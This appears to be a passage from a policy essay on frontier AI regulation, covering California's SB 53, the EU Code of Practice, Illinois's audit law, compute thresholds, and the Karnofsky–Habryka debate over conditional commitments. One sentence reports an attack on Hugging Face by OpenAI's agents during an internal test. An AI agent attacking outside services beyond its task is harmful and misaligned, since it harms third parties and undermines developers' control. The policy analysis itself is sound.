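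SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer must explain how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. These requirements recognisably cover four of METR's five questions from 2023, those on limits, protections, evaluation and accountability. The fifth was whether the lab would pause if it passed a limit without adequate safeguards. On this point, the statute requires the developer only to explain how it takes its assessments into account when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

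People on the company side confirm the connection. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing consists of requiring "an RSP-ish policy". Both have an interest in this account because it credits their own work, but the text of the statute supports it.

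Other states then drew on California's law. Illinois modelled its law in significant part on the California and New York statutes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A few drafting choices in California have therefore had a wide effect.

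Karnofsky's 2024 timetable was about right on when frameworks would be required, but he expected formal standards and outside audits to come before legislation. The legislation came first, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

### What the laws leave to the lab

Two labs can both comply with SB 53 even if one promises to withhold a model that gives novices any measurable help with a biological weapon, and the other promises to do so only if the model can guide them through every step. The lab with the stricter promise takes on more legal risk, because it would break the law by releasing a model that its rival could release lawfully.

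A lab can also change its promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not require the company to keep that promise. Labs can also write a separate document for legal purposes, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and leave their more ambitious voluntary policies outside the law.

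The EU code comes closest to a real conditional commitment. Its signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted this measure and asked how he could claim that no regulation came close to requiring a pause. The objection has merit, because the code does require a signatory to stop if it finds the risks unacceptable, and the Commission can investigate whether the company has met its duties under the Act. But the signatory writes the criteria for "acceptable", subject to some requirements about their form, so Karnofsky is right that the code does not fix a particular safeguard or a particular point at which work must halt.

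A March 2025 draft of the code told developers to meet at least RAND's SL3 security level or an equivalent, but the final version dropped that requirement. Each signatory instead defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside attackers below state level, among others. RAND's research shaped the kinds of attacker a company must consider, but the signatory decides how much protection is enough.

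Legislators added some duties that few labs had volunteered for. In California, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Illinois will require similar summaries for its emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues had argued in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, so rules that apply only at release come too late. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in an internal test was the kind of event they had in mind. A summary sent to a state agency would probably not have prevented it, but would at least tell officials what the company thought the risks were.

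The Illinois audit is the biggest advance on the earlier laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The enrolled bill, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, also covers auditors' access and the publication of results. This should help show whether labs keep their promises, which outsiders can rarely check now. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, so it may miss the same things as the procedural reviews in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

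### Training compute as a legal trigger

Compute thresholds went largely from research into law without first becoming central to the labs' policies. Labs had used increases in compute to decide when to repeat their tests, whereas legislators use a fixed amount of compute to decide which models the law covers.

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

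*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

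A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* gives 10²⁶ operations as probably more compute than any model had been trained with at the time. Three months later, President Biden used the same number in an executive order. The timing suggests that the paper influenced the order, but the matching number is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵, so anyone who wanted a power of ten just above the best existing model would have picked 10²⁶.

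| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | A licence to export unpublished weights to many countries | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
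| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk | Stands; applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model | Stands; in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model | Stands; in force from January 2027 |

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and because nobody has to agree on what a dangerous capability is. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take a ninth as many two years later, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a model with that ability would fall far below California's threshold. Sara Hooker of Cohere's research lab, one of the paper's listed authors, became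 a prominent critic of compute thresholds in 2024.

Anderljung and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They called compute an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous, and said the definition should later consider other features. The laws allow for such changes. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it, and a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which removes one easy way to avoid the threshold.

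Some researchers had wanted governments to adopt much stricter rules based on compute. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favour of RSPs, suggests that governments might require extra protective measures before anyone trains a larger model, or limit how fast training compute grows. None of the rules in the table does either of these things. A developer that crosses a threshold must assess, report and protect, and may then train a model ten times larger. The rescinded export rule came closest to a licence, but it controlled where the weights could go, not whether a lab could create them.

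### A floor or a ceiling?

Karnofsky hoped the voluntary policies of 2023 would serve as a minimum that stricter regulation could build on if governments became determined to reduce the risks. If governments lost interest, he thought, the policies might be the best protection available. He now observes that regulators find it much easier to require something companies already do, because officials care a great deal about whether a rule would slow the industry.

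If a law can only require what labs already do, a lab that declines to adopt a safeguard makes it harder to mandate that safeguard. Two bills that went further than the labs' practice suggest that this happened, and that company lobbying contributed.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and obtained several, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and might give the public a false sense of security. A group of experts he convened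 then recommended an approach that relied more on transparency, which became the basis for SB 53.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a similar ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, in June 2025. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million.

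Both states moved from a rule that judged a lab's decision to one that required the lab to describe it. The largest companies wanted this change, but they may not have been the only cause. Both governors had their own reasons to protect an important local industry, and a standard of "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply when experts disagree about what the risks are. Companies also don't always get the policy they want. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology firms and investors had backed the ban.

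Research supplied one of the arguments for milder laws. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could become hard to change, burden small developers and even hinder work on safety. They advised governments to invest in standards and testing before adopting stricter measures. That advice was reasonable in 2023, but a company that wants no binding safeguards can repeat it indefinitely unless somebody specifies how good the tests must be before stricter measures begin.

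Illinois's law shows that legislators are willing to go somewhat beyond existing practice. The state went significantly further than California and New York by requiring audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, less than two years after Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement. By then, Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its procedures and most labs used some outside testers, which fits Karnofsky's theory that practice comes first. But a compulsory annual audit, with published results and a penalty for skipping it, goes well beyond what most companies had volunteered.

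### Why formal standards fell behind

Formal standards were supposed to fill in the detail of the EU's AI Act, as they have for EU product safety laws since the 1980s. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system be "sufficiently robust", which means little until a standard defines how to measure robustness. Companies benefit from following an officially recognised standard because regulators then presume that they meet the legal requirement.

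In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was given the job and missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. The first of the requested standards to reach public comment, on quality management, did so in October 2025, and that month CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the rest. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties that the standards were meant to explain. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028.

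The Code of Practice took about ten months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025, and was roughly ten weeks late. Independent experts drafted it and revised it after several rounds of comments, so national standards bodies did not have to reach consensus and vote on the text. The experts could also start from frameworks that a dozen labs had already written. JTC 21 had a wider and in some ways harder task, since its standards have to work for everything from medical devices to exam marking, and thousands of companies may have to follow them.

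JTC 21 was asked to write standards for high-risk uses of AI, not for the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. Developers of those models can rely on the code until a recognised standard for them exists, which could take years because the committee is so far behind on its original task.

There is also no test, comparable to a load test for a crane, that a standards committee could specify to show that a language model will never help with a weapon or pursue a goal of its own. Giving the committee more time would not solve this. If it set a numerical limit anyway, it would officially approve a number that might have little to do with safety.

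The usual solution is to standardise the developer's process. The developer has to search for hazards in a documented way, choose its measures and pass marks, test the system, record who judged the remaining risk acceptable and why, and keep monitoring the system in use. An auditor can check these steps without knowing whether the system is safe. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, requiring testing against measures and thresholds that the developer has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

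A rule that pass marks must exist before the test would have settled one of the open questions about OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also stop a company from lowering the pass mark after seeing a disappointing result. But if the standard covers only the process, a company can earn a presumption of conformity, a legal presumption that its system is safe enough, by following good procedures with badly chosen measures. Complaints and later studies may reveal that mistake in a recruitment tool, but with a catastrophic risk, it might not be discovered until the catastrophe happens.

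### Did the strategy pay off?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, which started an argument about whether people worried about AI should have pursued this route at all. Much of the argument took place in the comments on Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum run by his main critic, Oliver Habryka.

Habryka argues that in 2023 the AI safety community could either tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for immediate limits, or ask policymakers and AI companies to accept conditional commitments that would take effect later. He estimates that about 60% of the community's talent and funding went into the conditional plan, including the organisations that develop tests for dangerous capabilities. He thinks the plan failed, and wrote that "if-then commitments are dead", because the tests never became clear enough to trigger anything and legislators showed little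 interest in laws with such triggers.

He would have preferred what he calls direct regulation, such as making developers liable for harm, halting the construction of data centres, taxing AI chips or requiring extensive audits. Above all, he wanted people to tell policymakers plainly about the danger of extinction. He believes that those who take the subject seriously usually conclude that governments must prevent superintelligence.

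Karnofsky replied that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped, and that this was an even bigger problem for immediate limits than for conditional ones. He had seen compute thresholds that triggered reports, but almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. He pointed to SB 53 and the EU code as laws with significant elements of the conditional approach, while advocacy for a pause had, in his view, made no progress. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have deprived researchers of valuable opportunities to study better models and barely reduced the risk of catastrophe.

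They also disagreed about how much of the field's effort the strategy had taken up. Karnofsky said that interest in testing predated conditional commitments and had other benefits, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant responded by listing more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years, many of them in research, grant-making or student programmes. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated Anthropic's share of the effort, and estimated that the RSP had driven perhaps 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work. Nobody in the exchange had a proper count, so the 60% figure is only an informed guess.

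Karnofsky and Habryka disagree partly because they compare conditional commitments with different things. Karnofsky mostly compares them with explicit attempts to slow AI down, which have produced no law. Habryka compares them with any rule that burdens developers immediately, and he counts the AI Act as closer to his side because its duties apply without waiting for a model to pass a capability test. By that definition, direct regulation has done rather well. SB 1047, which he cites for its liability provisions, needed only the governor's signature to become law. But it would also have required a safety protocol much like a lab's own framework, so it doesn't fully support either side.

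Habryka overstates his case when he says that no company or country signed on to conditional commitments, since sixteen companies did so in Seoul and the EU code contains one. His claim about the statutes is better supported, because California turned the written framework into law but left out the condition that was supposed to give it force. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who in 2023 had called good RSPs "pauses done right", conceded in the same discussion that the case for RSPs had always depended on their becoming regulation. He said this was now "extremely unlikely", so people should expect less from RSPs. Since SB 53 was already in force, he presumably meant regulation that would make a lab stop.

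Karnofsky notes that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak, a few months after leading scientists had begun to warn publicly about catastrophe. If so, direct advocacy had its best chance when many of the people who might have done it were working on company policies, which suggests that their choice in 2023 gave up a larger opportunity. Karnofsky could answer that if those warnings did not persuade lawmakers to pass a limit, a few more advocates would not have either. No evidence from the period can settle this, because nobody tried the alternative on a similar scale.

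In remarks that thezvi quotes, Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise. His main complaint is that others spent years relying on the policy.

Another commenter, MalcolmMcLeod, argued that frontier developers help create political will rather than merely observe it, and that Amodei had made a pause seem less acceptable by dismissing the possibility in his essays. Seven months later Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk endorsed at least part of his argument within days. The speed of that response supports MalcolmMcLeod's view, though Karnofsky could reply that the response had not led to a law by early December.
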